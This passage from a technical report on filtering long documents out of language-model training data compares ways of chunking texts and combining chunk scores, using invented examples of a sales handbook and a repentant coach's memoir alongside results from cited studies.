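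Adding the preceding paragraph to a chunk restores a speaker or target mentioned nearby, such as the confused customers, but not one mentioned several pages back. Unlike overlap, this method lets the classifier learn to treat the added text as background and score only the chunk. It requires a marker between the added paragraph and the chunk, and training examples in the same format.

A summary can give a chunk context from further back in the document. In Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval*, a language model reads the whole document and writes 50 to 100 tokens that place each chunk within it. This reduced the share of relevant documents missing from the top 20 search results from 5.7% to 3.7%, while generic summaries of the whole document brought very limited gains. The method cost $1.02 per million document tokens at 2024 prices, so applying it to the 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb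 would have cost about $15 million. A developer who has a capable model read every document could instead ask that model to score each one directly.

Late chunking gives chunks context without adding text. *Late Chunking* (Günther, Mohr and colleagues, 2024) reverses the usual order by encoding the text before cutting it. An encoder with a long window processes the whole text, so every token's vector can draw on all the other tokens. The program then cuts the text and averages the vectors within each chunk. In the paper's example, from a Wikipedia article on Berlin, one chunk refers to the city only as "its". That chunk's similarity to the word "Berlin" rose from 0.71 with ordinary chunking to 0.82 with late chunking. Similarly, the vector for "them" in chunk 7 could carry information from another chunk about confused customers.

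Late chunking raised the average score on four retrieval collections by 1.5 to 1.9 points out of 100. It didn't help when the surrounding text was unrelated to the passage sought. For texts longer than the encoder's window, Günther and colleagues apply it to large overlapping stretches, so a chunk still gets no context from outside its stretch.

The following table gives the costs for Text A, assuming 512-token chunks, 15 tokens for a title and heading, and 100 tokens for a paragraph:

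| Context added | Extra tokens for the classifier | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| Title and heading | 150 (3%) | None |
| 64-token overlap | 704 (14%) | Two more chunks to score |
| Preceding paragraph | 900 (18%) | Training with marked context |
| Description by a language model | 500 to 1,000 (10% to 20%) | A large model reads the whole text |
| Late chunking | 0 | A window of at least 5,120 tokens and, in a plain encoder, ten times as many attention comparisons |

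If the classifier accepts only 512 tokens, adding context to a chunk leaves less room for the chunk's own text. With 100 tokens of context, 412 remain for the text, so the handbook needs 13 chunks.

### Two retrieval studies from 2026

Zhou and colleagues compared six ways of cutting texts, each with four embedding models, on two search tasks. The first task was to find the right documents in a collection, using six sets of financial, scientific, medical and argumentative texts from the BEIR benchmark. The second was to find the right passage within a single book, using GutenQA, a set of 3,000 questions about 100 literary works. Scores on both tasks are higher when the right results appear nearer the top, but they use different scales, so the document scores can't be compared with the passage scores. The table averages the results over the four models.

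| Way of cutting | Documents, ordinary chunking | Documents, late chunking | Passages, ordinary chunking | Passages, late chunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Fixed windows of 256 tokens | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Groups of five sentences | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Topic change by sentence similarity | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| LumberChunker | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
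| Propositions | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.37 |

The choice of method hardly mattered for finding documents, except that propositions did badly. LumberChunker was clearly best at finding passages, though some of its lead may come from chunk size, because Zhou and colleagues counted a chunk as correct if it overlapped the right paragraph at all, which favours longer chunks. LumberChunker is also very slow. It processed 1.11 documents a second, compared with 1,854 for paragraph splitting, so a million documents would take more than ten days instead of nine minutes.

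Picking out chunk 7 from the rest of Text A is more like finding a passage than finding a document. When the task was to find a passage, late chunking lowered the score in 21 of 24 combinations of model and method. The average loss ranged from 4% with one model to 53% with another. Zhou and colleagues suspect that late chunking adds the themes of the whole book to every chunk's embedding, which makes the chunks harder to tell apart. The handbook's nine harmless chapters could make chunk 7 harder to distinguish in the same way. A classifier trained on late-chunked vectors might learn to compensate, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test one.

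The other study compares cutting a long text with training the model on longer inputs. In *ItColBERT*, Nello (2026) built an Italian search model that reads 512 tokens and tested it on 10,000 documents with a median length of 2,666 tokens, so it read only 20.2% of the text. Nello then split the documents into 2,000-character chunks with a 200-character overlap and gave each document the score of its highest-scoring chunk. This raised the search score from 0.401 to 0.461 without retraining.

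To test the alternative, Nello trained two further models on identical data, one with 512-token inputs and the other with 1,024:

| Training input | Score without chunking | Score with chunking |
|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 0.390 | 0.458 |
| 1,024 tokens | 0.419 | 0.454 |

Neither difference between the two models was statistically significant, and chunking helped both. It took 999 seconds instead of 148, and about six times the memory. The comparison rests on 104 queries and one training run per model. Even the longer input covered less than half of a typical document, so the result doesn't show that cutting a text works better than reading it whole. It does suggest that a developer whose classifier truncates documents should try scoring the rest of each document before any new training.

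### From finding a topic to judging a stance

A search for "false deadlines in sales" should find texts that recommend, describe or warn against them, but a classifier for endorsement has to pick out only those that recommend them. The embeddings used in retrieval are poor at making this distinction.

*Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) tested embedding models on finding arguments for or against a given claim. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the best model tested, 39.7% of the results were about the right claim but took the wrong side. Adding a second model to re-rank the results only reduced this to 38.5%. Fine-tuning on pairs of opposing arguments reduced it to 2%, so embeddings can represent stance when trained to. However, the fine-tuned model was less sensitive to topic. On another test set, the share of results that took the requested side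 on the wrong claim rose from 5.6% to 12.9%.

Retrieval results are a fair guide to how much compute each way of cutting a text takes and how much of the text it leaves unread, but they are weak evidence of which cuts preserve signs of endorsement. A chunk can lose the words that show whether the author approves of manipulation and still be easy to find, because it keeps its topic.

*Comparing Architectures for Supervised Political Scaling* (2026) is the closest test of chunk size for scoring an attitude. It describes ModernBERT models that score party manifestos on political scales such as left to right, using chunks of one to about 300 sentences. Chunks of around 100 sentences best reproduced the parties' actual left–right positions, rather than just their order. At 20 words a sentence, such a chunk has 2,000 words, which is about half the length of Text A and far more than the 512 tokens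 that many classifiers accept. But a manifesto argues for its position from beginning to end, while the handbook recommends deception in one chapter out of ten, so the rest of a chunk that size would outweigh the recommendation.

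## What do the maximum and the mean of chunk scores each get wrong?

With small chunks, the handbook's nine decent chapters don't affect the score for chunk 7. But the developer still has to combine the ten chunk scores into one document score, and the decent chapters can outweigh the bad one at that step too.

Suppose a fairly good classifier scores chunk 7 of Text A at 0.90 and the other nine chunks at 0.05 each. In Text B, it scores the eight chunks of advice at 0.80 each and the two chunks that reject the advice at 0.05 each.

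### Seven formulas

The table applies seven aggregation rules to these scores. In the formulas, n is the number of chunks, s₁ to sₙ are their scores, and ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are their lengths in tokens.

| Rule | Formula | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | the largest of s₁ … sₙ | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Mean | (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n | 0.135 | 0.65 |
| Length-weighted mean | (ℓ₁s₁ + … + ℓₙsₙ) / (ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ) | 0.135 | 0.65 |
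| Mean of the top k, here k = 2 | (sum of the k largest scores) / k | 0.475 | 0.80 |
| High quantile, here the 90th percentile | the lowest score that at least 90% of chunks do not exceed | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Share over a threshold, here 0.5 | (number of chunks above 0.5) / n | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Noisy-OR | 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − sₙ) | 0.94 | over 0.999 |

If the developer flags documents that score above 0.5, every rule flags the memoir, but only the maximum and noisy-OR flag the handbook. The mean of the top two chunk scores is just too low to flag the handbook, but would be high enough if the false deadlines continued into chunk 8. The 90th percentile ignores the highest-scoring tenth of a text, which is one chunk of the handbook but ten chunks of a text ten times as long, so it could miss 3,800 words of manipulative advice.

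The plain mean and the length-weighted mean agree here because all the chunks are the same length. They differ when a text ends in a short chunk. If a 1,100-token text has two full chunks that score 0.05 and a last chunk of 76 tokens that scores 0.90, the plain mean is 0.33 and the length-weighted mean is 0.11.

*A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions* (2018), a study of sound recognition, describes weighted averages that compromise between the maximum and the mean by giving higher scores more weight. The simplest uses each score as its own weight, so the document score is the sum of the squared scores divided by the sum of the scores. This gives 0.62 for the handbook and 0.79 for the memoir.

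None of these formulas depends on the order of the chunks. If the coach had apologised in the first two chunks and then gone back to recommending the tricks, the memoir's scores would be the same.

### When is one bad chunk enough?

The usual justification for the maximum comes from multiple-instance learning, a branch of machine learning in which labels belong to groups of items, called bags, rather than to individual items. Here the document is the bag and its chunks are the items. Under the most common assumption, known as the standard assumption, a bag is positive if at least one of its items is positive, and negative otherwise (Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues, *Multiple Instance Learning*, 2016). The maximum implements this rule directly (*The Weakest Link Tells It All*, 2026).

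Noisy-OR rests on the same assumption but treats each score as a probability, such as a 90% chance that chunk 7 endorses manipulation and a 5% chance for each of the other chunks. If these chances are independent, noisy-OR gives the probability that at least one chunk endorses manipulation.

In other problems, the whole counts as positive only if it contains more than one positive item. Carbonneau and colleagues give the example of a traffic jam, which takes more than one car. *Kernel Self-Attention in Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2020) describes a scale for bowel inflammation on which one grade requires white blood cells in more than half of the small glands in a tissue sample. The share of chunks that score above a threshold suits cases like these.

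The maximum is the right rule if a developer thinks one bad section should mark the whole handbook, which is the standard assumption, and if the chunk scores are accurate. If the developer wants to know how much of a text endorses manipulation, the share or the length-weighted mean is the right measure. All three give the memoir a high score, because eight of its ten chunks score high.

### How the mean loses a bad chapter

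If one chunk scores 0.90 and all the others score 0.05, the mean of n chunks is 0.05 + 0.85/n. The mean is 0.135 for the ten-chunk handbook, 0.067 for a 50-chunk version and 0.059 for a 100-chunk version, although the advice to deceive confused customers is just as easy to follow in all three.

Lowering the threshold on the mean to 0.1 would flag the ten-chunk handbook, but it would also flag a harmless guide to consumer rights in which every chunk scores 0.15 because the subject is sales tricks. The guide has a higher mean than the handbook, so no threshold on the mean can flag the handbook without also flagging the guide. The maximum separates them, at 0.90 for the handbook and 0.15 for the guide.

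Research on watermarks, statistical patterns that some language models leave in their choice of words, shows that whole-text averages can miss nearly all watermarked passages. *Efficiently Identifying Watermarked Segments in Mixed-Source Texts* (2024) reports tests with 300 watermarked tokens in a text of 3,000, a tenth of the text, as in the handbook. Depending on how many false alarms the test allowed, a detector that scored the whole text found 0% to 3.8% of the watermarked segments, while a method that searched for segments found 72% to 100%. In texts of 9,000 tokens, the whole-text detector found none.

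The mean can still be the better choice when the signal is spread through a text. *Lost in a Single Vector* (2026) compares ways of combining chunk vectors to search long documents. The maximum found every pass key planted in a long text, but on three more realistic tasks it scored 27, 25 and 44 out of 100, while the mean scored 65, 51 and 86. Those experiments combined vectors, which describe everything in a chunk, so the maximum may do less damage to scores for a single attribute. *A Survey of Long-Document Retrieval in the PLM and LLM Era* (2025) describes the same trade-off for search scores, where simple rules for combining them can give one high-scoring passage too much weight or lose signals spread over many.

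Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used the mean to filter training data for toxicity. They scored each sentence separately, because the classifier had been trained mostly on short comments, and dropped documents with a poor average. They also tried keeping every document and putting a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence, which gave the best balance between safety and capability. The average toxicity of the model's output was 0.0011 with the markers, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary training. Marking sentences requires no document score, so a bad sentence's score isn't diluted by the sentences around it. But the comparison with filtering doesn't show how much harm the averaging did, because marking also kept every document in the training data. The models also had only 124 million parameters.

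### How the maximum collects false alarms

A harmless document passes the maximum rule only if every one of its chunks passes. Let q be the false-alarm rate per chunk. If errors are independent, all n chunks pass with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the false-alarm rate per document is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

To hold this at 2%, the developer needs q = 1 − 0.98^(1/n), which is very close to 0.02/n. A text with ten times as many chunks therefore needs a rate per chunk about ten times lower.

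| Chunks | Tokens | Harmless documents flagged at 2% per chunk | Rate per chunk needed for 2% per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 5,120 | 18% | 0.20% |
| 50 | 25,600 | 64% | 0.040% |
| 100 | 51,200 | 87% | 0.020% |
| 151 | 77,312 | 95% | 0.013% |

The last row is the length of the median book in Freeburg's census. A classifier that correctly classifies 98% of harmless chunks would therefore flag almost any harmless book. Checking that a classifier is good enough is also laborious, because a rate of 0.020% is one false alarm in 5,000 chunks. A developer would need about 50,000 chunks known to be harmless to expect ten false alarms.

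Real errors are not independent, and how they are distributed across texts strongly affects how many texts are wrongly flagged. In the worst case, described by Carbonneau and colleagues, a classifier wrongly flags 1% of the items in every negative bag, so it is right about 99% of the items and wrong about every bag. For texts of 100 chunks, this is one false alarm per text. The same number of false alarms would affect only 1% of the texts if they were concentrated in as few texts as possible, and 63% if they were independent.

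False alarms for manipulation would probably cluster, because a classifier that misreads one chunk of a guide to consumer rights is likely to misread the next one too. Suppose that 5% of harmless texts discuss manipulation, and that the classifier wrongly flags 30% of their chunks and 0.53% of the chunks in other harmless texts. The average is still 2% per chunk. The maximum would then flag 10% of harmless ten-chunk texts and 44% of harmless 100-chunk texts, compared with 18% and 87% if each chunk independently had a 2% chance of being wrongly flagged.

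The clustering lowers the total number of wrongly flagged texts but concentrates them among those that discuss manipulation. Even at ten chunks, the rule flags 97% of such texts, including the warnings and court reports that a developer would most want to keep.

Overlapping chunks add another dependence between errors, since the scorer can misjudge a shared passage in both chunks. *WaterSeeker* (2024), which describes a search for watermarks in long texts, treats the effect of overlap as too hard to calculate by formula. It instead allows one false alarm per million windows and then checks the rate per document by simulation. A developer could similarly run the whole procedure on long documents known to be harmless and count how many it flags.

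### Why noisy-OR fails on long texts

Noisy-OR can flag a harmless text even if the classifier makes no clear mistake on any chunk. If every chunk scores 0.05, the document score is 1 − 0.95ⁿ for n chunks. This is 0.40 for ten chunks, passes 0.5 at 14 and reaches 0.99 by 100. Any long enough text scores near 1, so the score mostly measures length.

Noisy-OR treats each low score as independent evidence. But all the chunks of a sales manual may score 0.05 for the same weak reason, such as frequent use of "customer" and "offer", and noisy-OR counts that reason once per chunk.

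Wang, Li and Metze (2018) found in *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning* that this can also spoil training. They trained speech recognisers on recordings labelled only with the speech sounds they contained. The recogniser got 41% of sounds wrong with the maximum and 92% with noisy-OR. An ordinary system that was also given the order of the sounds got 15% wrong.

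In one recording, the noisy-OR system gave a sound that was present a score of only about 0.02 at each of 130 time steps. These scores combined to 0.93, so the system appeared to have found the sound, and training did not raise the individual scores. On a separate task, labelling whole recordings with sounds such as train horns, the two rules did about equally well.

A chunk classifier trained on document labels could have the same problem. For example, a noisy-OR classifier might label whole handbooks correctly and still give chunk 7 a tiny score. Training with the maximum instead corrects only the highest-scoring chunk in each document, which can make training unstable, according to *The Weakest Link Tells It All*.

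### Thresholds that depend on length

One way to reduce false alarms under the maximum is to raise the threshold for longer texts. The developer collects the scores of many harmless chunks and finds the scores that 2%, 0.20% and 0.020% of them exceed. These become the thresholds for texts of one, ten and 100 chunks respectively. Suppose they are 0.50, 0.85 and 0.97. Chunk 7, at 0.90, would then get the ten-chunk handbook flagged but not a 100-chunk version, so raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also misses bad chapters in long books.

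With the mean, the threshold should fall as texts get longer, because the average of many harmless chunks varies less than the average of a few. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026), which is about detecting AI-written text, gives a formula for scores that are averaged over tokens. Applied to chunks, it is

threshold = μ + zσ / √(ρn)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of harmless chunk scores, and z is 2.05 for a false-alarm rate of 2%. The factor ρ, between 0 and 1, corrects for dependence between chunks. At ρ = 0.5, ten chunks provide only as much information as five independent ones.

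If μ is 0.05, σ is 0.10 and the chunks are independent, the threshold is 0.115 for ten chunks and 0.07 for 100. The ten-chunk handbook's mean of 0.135 now exceeds the threshold, but at ρ = 0.5 the threshold would be 0.142 and the handbook would pass. The 100-chunk version, with a mean of 0.059, passes in either case. Lowering the threshold as n grows doesn't offset dilution, because the effect of one bad chunk on the mean shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the margin above μ shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n.

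The formula also assumes that harmless texts of all lengths have the same average score, which was not true in the AI-text data. It predicts that a threshold set at 200 tokens would flag 36% of ten-token human-written texts, but when *How Short Is Too Short?* accounts for the shift in the average, the prediction drops to 2.5%. It is therefore safer to group harmless documents by length and choose a threshold for each group that flags 2% of it. This also accounts for clustered errors, as long as there are enough long harmless documents to measure.

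The developer can also count flagged chunks. With a false alarm rate of 2% per chunk, a harmless text of 100 chunks should have about two false alarms, with a standard deviation of 1.4 if errors are independent. One flagged chunk in a text of that length is therefore no cause for concern, but eight would be more than four standard deviations above the expected number.

Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2010), in *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, worked out when each approach is best for detecting a signal among a very large number, p, of noisy measurements. Looking at the largest value is the best possible test when at most about p^(1/4) of the measurements carry a signal (for 100 chunks, that would be about three). Summing the squares of all the values is best when about √p or more do (about ten chunks). In between, neither test is the best possible, and they recommend "higher criticism",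 which tries every threshold and picks the one where the number of values above it is most surprising.

These results assume bell-shaped noise and are exact only as p grows without limit, so the figures for 100 chunks are a rough guide. The results still suggest that no single rule will be best both for a handbook with one bad chapter and for a book with hints of approval on every tenth page.

### A filter that flags a document if any chunk passes the threshold

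O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used the maximum in a filter for dangerous biology. They wanted to know whether a model that had never read about the subject would be hard to turn into a tool for making biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on a final 50 billion tokens with more science.

The filter has two stages. The first uses a list of technical terms that a large language model extracted from 15,231 papers on risky biology. After further checks, 6,178 terms remained, such as "polyomavirus". A document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the training data without further review, as did 91.58% of documents in the main training stage and 90.64% in the final one. On a test set of papers and web pages, the keyword list flagged 98% of the risky documents, but only 44% of the documents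 it flagged were risky.

The second stage runs the documents that the keywords pick out through ModernBERT, which O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents. It splits any document longer than the model's 8,192-token window into chunks and removes the whole document if any chunk scores above 0.0105. They settled on a value that removed about 5% of the documents in the final stage, so the low threshold does not mean that a 1% chance of danger is too much. With the invented scores for Texts A and B, the same threshold would remove every document, since even the harmless chunks score 0.05.

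They compared several combinations of the two stages. The table shows the share of documents removed, the accuracy on multiple-choice questions about risky biology (25% is chance) and the average score on four tests of general ability.

| Filter | Removed, main stage | Removed, final stage | Risky biology | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 43.0% | 56.1% |
| Keywords only | 8.42% | 9.36% | 35.4% | 55.5% |
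| Keywords, with ModernBERT added in the final stage | 8.42% | 4.96% | 34.0% | 57.9% |

Filtering made the models clearly worse at risky biology and did no consistent harm elsewhere. It was also hard to teach the filtered models the missing material by training them on up to 300 million tokens of biology papers. In a version that used both filter stages throughout, raising ModernBERT's threshold to 0.5 cut the share of documents removed to 0.94% in the main training stage and 2.02% in the final one.

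Using both filter stages on all the data took 0.83% as much computation as training the model. About half of that went into generating extra examples to train the classifier. The total was low partly because ModernBERT processed only the 8% to 9% of documents that the keywords picked out. If it had processed every document, the total would have been about 3.5%, assuming the other documents were of similar length.

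A filter for manipulation might have to work without a keyword stage. Polite advice to invent a deadline contains no word as distinctive as "polyomavirus", so keywords would probably either miss chunk 7 or match a large share of all writing about sales.

O'Brien and colleagues did not compare the maximum with the mean, and their study provides little evidence about how well the maximum works on books. The web documents averaged about 1,220 tokens, so at most 15% of them can have been longer than the 8,192-token window. For nearly all the documents that ModernBERT scored, the maximum was probably just the score of a single chunk. Both invented texts would also fit into one window.

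### Does the case for over-filtering carry over to manipulation?

O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much, to miss as little as possible. The removed documents included a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, a news report on oil prices and a programmer's question about disguising source code. They did not measure the filter's accuracy on the actual training data because labelling enough of it would have been too much work, but they acknowledge that the false-alarm rate is probably high.

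Their choice makes sense for facts. A fact about a virus may appear in only a few documents, and a model can learn it from any that the filter misses. In *DETER* (2026), which uses medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, a filtered model with about a billion parameters needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly one book, to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues found much greater resistance, but they used larger models and a different test, so it is unclear how much text a filter can safely miss.

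Losing harmless documents barely worsened their test results, although the tests would not detect every loss. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), a classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were about medicine. Removing the whole handbook because of chunk 7 would be even more wasteful.

Endorsement of manipulation is different because the developer is trying to change how the model tends to act rather than what it knows. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without knowing any particular fact. Similarly, a model can manipulate someone by inventing a deadline without having read a sales handbook.

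*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) provides further evidence that a model may even benefit from seeing bad conduct. Models trained on more toxic text produced more toxic output at first but were easier to make less toxic afterwards, though too much toxic text seemed to reverse the benefit. When Tice and colleagues combined their keyword filter with added good examples, the model did about as well as with the good examples alone. If the same is true of manipulation, missing a few handbooks would matter much less than missing a few virology papers.

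False alarms would probably matter more for a manipulation filter than for a biology filter. A biology filter that is too strict removes articles about basketball and oil, which teach the model nothing about biological weapons. The texts a manipulation filter would wrongly remove, such as consumer advice, court reports and memoirs of regret, show manipulation and explain what is wrong with it. If such texts help a model reject manipulation, as the rewritten texts in *Safety Pretraining* seemed to help models refuse harmful requests, removing them could defeat the filter's purpose.

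None of these studies tested manipulation, but on present evidence a developer has less reason to accept a high false-alarm rate for manipulation than for biology, and more reason to spend money on a classifier that can tell endorsement from discussion. The best argument for over-filtering is that manipulation also involves know-how, such as a script for wearing down a tired customer. However, novels, news reports and warnings describe the same tricks, so a filter would have to remove a great deal of ordinary writing to keep them out of a model's training data.

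Removing less text per false alarm would also help. If the classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless chunks and the developer deletes only those chunks, the developer loses 2% of the harmless text, however long the documents are. Deleting every document with a flagged chunk would lose 87% of the harmless documents that have 100 chunks. *CORTEX* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does something like this for quality. It first drops poor documents, then drops poor sentences from the remaining ones and joins up what is left. Deleting only the flagged chunks would suit the handbook, but in the memoir it would remove all eight chunks of advice and leave two chunks of apology for tricks that the text no longer describes.

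## Do position weights or learned weights improve the document score?

None of the seven formulas uses the position of high-scoring chunks in the text. People judging a long text quickly tend to look at its first and last pages. An introduction usually states what the text is for, and a conclusion often gives the author's verdict, as the last chunk of Text B does. A developer could imitate these readers by giving more weight to chunks near the beginning and end, or by scoring only those chunks. Alternatively, a model could learn the weights from examples.

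Position can also mislead. A guide to seduction may open with "This book is for entertainment, and the author does not condone manipulation" and then recommend manipulation for 200 pages. Many texts also don't end with a verdict, and a handbook is more likely to end with an index or an order form.

### Giving later chunks more weight

The simplest scheme for a ten-chunk text gives chunk i a weight of i/55, because the numbers from 1 to 10 add up to 55:

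document score = (1·s₁ + 2·s₂ + … + 10·s₁₀) / 55

The last chunk then counts ten times as much as the first. A steeper version weights chunk i by i²/385. The table shows the results of both weightings on the same invented scores as before: 0.90 for chunk 7 of Text A, 0.80 for each chunk of advice in Text B, and 0.05 for every other chunk.

| Text | Mean | Weights i/55 | Weights i²/385 |
|---|---|---|---|
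| Text A | 0.135 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Text A with the false deadlines in chunk 1 | 0.135 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Text B | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Text B with the rejection moved to the front | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

Unlike the mean, the weighted score differs between a coach who recants and one who apologises first and then goes back to recommending the tricks. With a threshold of 0.5, however, the i/55 weights still flag both versions. The memoir falls below the threshold only if its last two chunks have more than 40% of the total weight. The i/55 weights give them 35%, but the steeper weights give them 47%, so the memoir is no longer flagged.

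However, the steeper weights would also clear a manual with eight chunks of manipulative advice followed by a price list and an index. Those last two chunks would also score 0.05, because a chunk scores low whether it rejects the earlier advice or has nothing to do with it.

The position weights barely change the handbook's score, because chunk 7 gets 13% of the weight instead of 10%. If the same advice were in the first chapter, it would count for less than it does in the unweighted mean. Position weights might suit a collection in which every text has the same format, such as product reviews that end with a verdict. In mixed web text, there is no good reason to expect the endorsement in any particular place.

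### Reading only the two ends

For FinePDFs, its collection of text from PDF files, Hugging Face gave the middle of long documents no weight. To find educational PDFs and remove spam, the team trained ModernBERT on labels from a large language model, Qwen3-235B, which graded about 300,000 samples with each of four prompts. By default, they scored only the first 2,048 tokens of a document. If it had more than 10,000 characters (roughly 1,700 words), they also scored the last 2,048 tokens and kept the larger of the two scores. Their comparisons of filters varied the prompt and the threshold, so they don't show how much scoring the end of the document helped.

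Keeping the larger score makes sense in a search for good material, because a PDF that opens with title pages and a table of contents can still qualify if its ending scores well. The same rule would flag a text for manipulation if either its beginning or its end endorsed manipulation.

If the rule used only the first and last 512-token chunks of Text A, it would cover the welcome to new staff and the advice on follow-up, and the handbook would score 0.05. The actual 2,048-token windows would cover chunks 1 to 4 and 7 to 10, which barely includes the false deadlines in chunk 7. Adding a one-chunk index at the end would push them into the unread middle. Even without the index, chunk 7 would make up only a quarter of the last window, which the word-count formula, with the same averages as before, would score at 0.18. In Text B, the first window contains only manipulative advice, so it scores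 high, and nothing in the last window, including the coach's withdrawal, can lower the result.

The rule uses at most 4,096 tokens per document. The median and mean document lengths that Freeburg reports for FinePDFs imply that this leaves at least 43% of the text unread.

Hugging Face used every page to identify a document's language. It tested two methods on five languages, either identifying the language of each page and averaging the results or processing the whole document at once. Averaging did slightly better and needed much less memory. A Portuguese report is in Portuguese on nearly every page, so averaging loses little. But if only one chapter of a handbook endorses manipulation, averaging can hide it because the other chapters lower the score.

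Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2019) made an early comparison of the beginning and end of a text in *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* They trained BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative and to sort Chinese news articles by topic. For texts too long for BERT, they tried three ways of truncating the text and three ways of combining chunk vectors from the whole text. The figures are error rates.

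| What the classifier used | Film reviews | Chinese news |
|---|---|---|
| First 510 tokens | 5.63% | 2.58% |
| Last 510 tokens | 5.44% | 3.17% |
| First 128 and last 382 tokens | 5.42% | 2.43% |
| Whole text, mean of chunk vectors | 5.89% | 2.83% |
| Whole text, maximum of chunk vectors | 5.71% | 2.47% |
| Whole text, learned weights | 5.49% | 2.65% |

The end was more useful than the beginning for reviews, and the beginning was more useful for news, probably because reviewers finish with a verdict and journalists start with the main fact. Using both ends worked better than every method that used the whole text. But only 13% of the reviews were too long for BERT, and the gap between the two best methods on reviews was five reviews out of 25,000. A review's opinion and an article's topic also tend to show throughout the text, so skipping the middle does little harm.

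### When the important passage is not at the beginning

Dai and Callan (2019) studied the same question for search in *Deeper Text Understanding for IR with Contextual Neural Language Modeling*. They split documents into overlapping 150-word passages and scored each for relevance to a query. They then compared three ways to score the document, using the first passage's score, the best passage's score or the sum of all the scores. For full-sentence queries about news, the results were 0.491, 0.529 and 0.524, where 1 is a perfect ranking. On web pages, the first passage alone did best, with 0.272 against 0.262 for the best passage and 0.261 for the sum.

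Dai and Callan had no labels for individual passages, so in training they gave each passage its document's label. As with truncated training texts, a passage can then lack the text that justifies its label.

Later work helps explain why the first passage did so well. In *Understanding Performance of Long-Document Ranking Models through Comprehensive Evaluation and Leaderboarding* (2022), Boytsov, Akinpelu and colleagues compared more than 20 long-document ranking models with versions that read only the first 512 tokens. Reading further improved results by at most 5% on average. They then located the relevant passages in one standard collection and estimated that 86% began within the first 477 tokens.

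So they built a collection in which the relevant passage never begins in the first 512 tokens. A model scored 1 if it always ranked the right document first, and closer to 0 the lower it ranked that document. A model that read only the first 512 tokens scored 0.016, worse than shuffling the candidates at random (0.052). Taking the maximum over all chunks gave 0.297.

Classification studies that find truncation harmless may therefore reflect their documents more than the method. In *Beyond Token Limits*, Sebők, Kovács and colleagues (2025) sorted laws, speeches and news reports into 21 policy topics. Cutting Longformer's input to 512 tokens made no significant difference, although every test document was at least that long. The opening of such documents may be enough to identify the topic, since a law about fishing quotas, for example, mentions fish from the title onwards.

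*ChuLo* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports F1 scores on European Union laws before and after the header and the opening statement of reasons were moved to the end. The score of a BERT that read the beginning fell from 0.731 to 0.705. The score of *ChuLo*'s own method, which compresses each chunk into one vector and gives key phrases extra weight, fell less, from 0.733 to 0.724. A baseline from *Efficient Classification of Long Documents Using Transformers* (2022), which adds randomly chosen sentences to the first 512 tokens, also fell less than the BERT, from 0.732 to 0.715.

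The closest test to Text A is in *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (Khan and T, 2026). Khan and T studied Laya, a small ModernBERT-based model that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. By default, Laya reads 512 tokens, including the question. They placed a short passage that determined the answer at one of seven positions in 1,000 or 1,800 tokens of irrelevant text. The table shows how often the released model and a version they fine-tuned on short texts answered correctly. Guessing would be right about 27% of the time.

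| What the model read | Released model | Fine-tuned on short texts |
|---|---|---|
| The beginning | 28% | 33% |
| The end | 32% | 33% |
| Half from the beginning, half from the end | 34% | 39% |
| Up to 2,048 tokens at once | 33% | 39% |
| Overlapping 312-token windows, most confident answer kept | 40% | 46% |

Reading only the two ends of a text missed passages in the middle. The overlapping windows worked about equally well at every position but required 6 to 11 runs of the model per text. Even so, the released model was wrong most of the time. Khan and T think the windows helped mainly because they left less irrelevant text around the passage.

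A long window didn't solve the problem because the model handled the text in it unevenly. When the released model could see the entire text, it got 60% right if the important passage came first but only 38% if 100 tokens of office boilerplate came before it. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) reports a similar bias towards early text in search models, based on comparing documents that had the same evidence sentence at the start or at the end. An encoder can therefore weight text by position even if nobody designed it to.

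Khan and T also gave Laya pairs of passages that expressed conflicting sentiments. When the passages were adjacent, the released model followed the later one 68% of the time. With 100 to 400 tokens of neutral text between them, it followed each about equally often. With 900 tokens between them, it followed the earlier one 71% of the time, even when its window covered both. The test used only 80 pairs, and neither passage in a pair referred to the other, whereas a withdrawal refers to the statement it withdraws. But a manipulation classifier that behaved this way could score a memoir differently depending on how many pages separated the advice from the regret.

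### Learning the weights

Instead of choosing weights by hand, a developer can train a model to choose them according to what each chunk contains. The standard method is attention pooling, which Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, developed for images cut into small patches. For a text, it works like this:

1. An encoder turns each chunk into a vector hᵢ.
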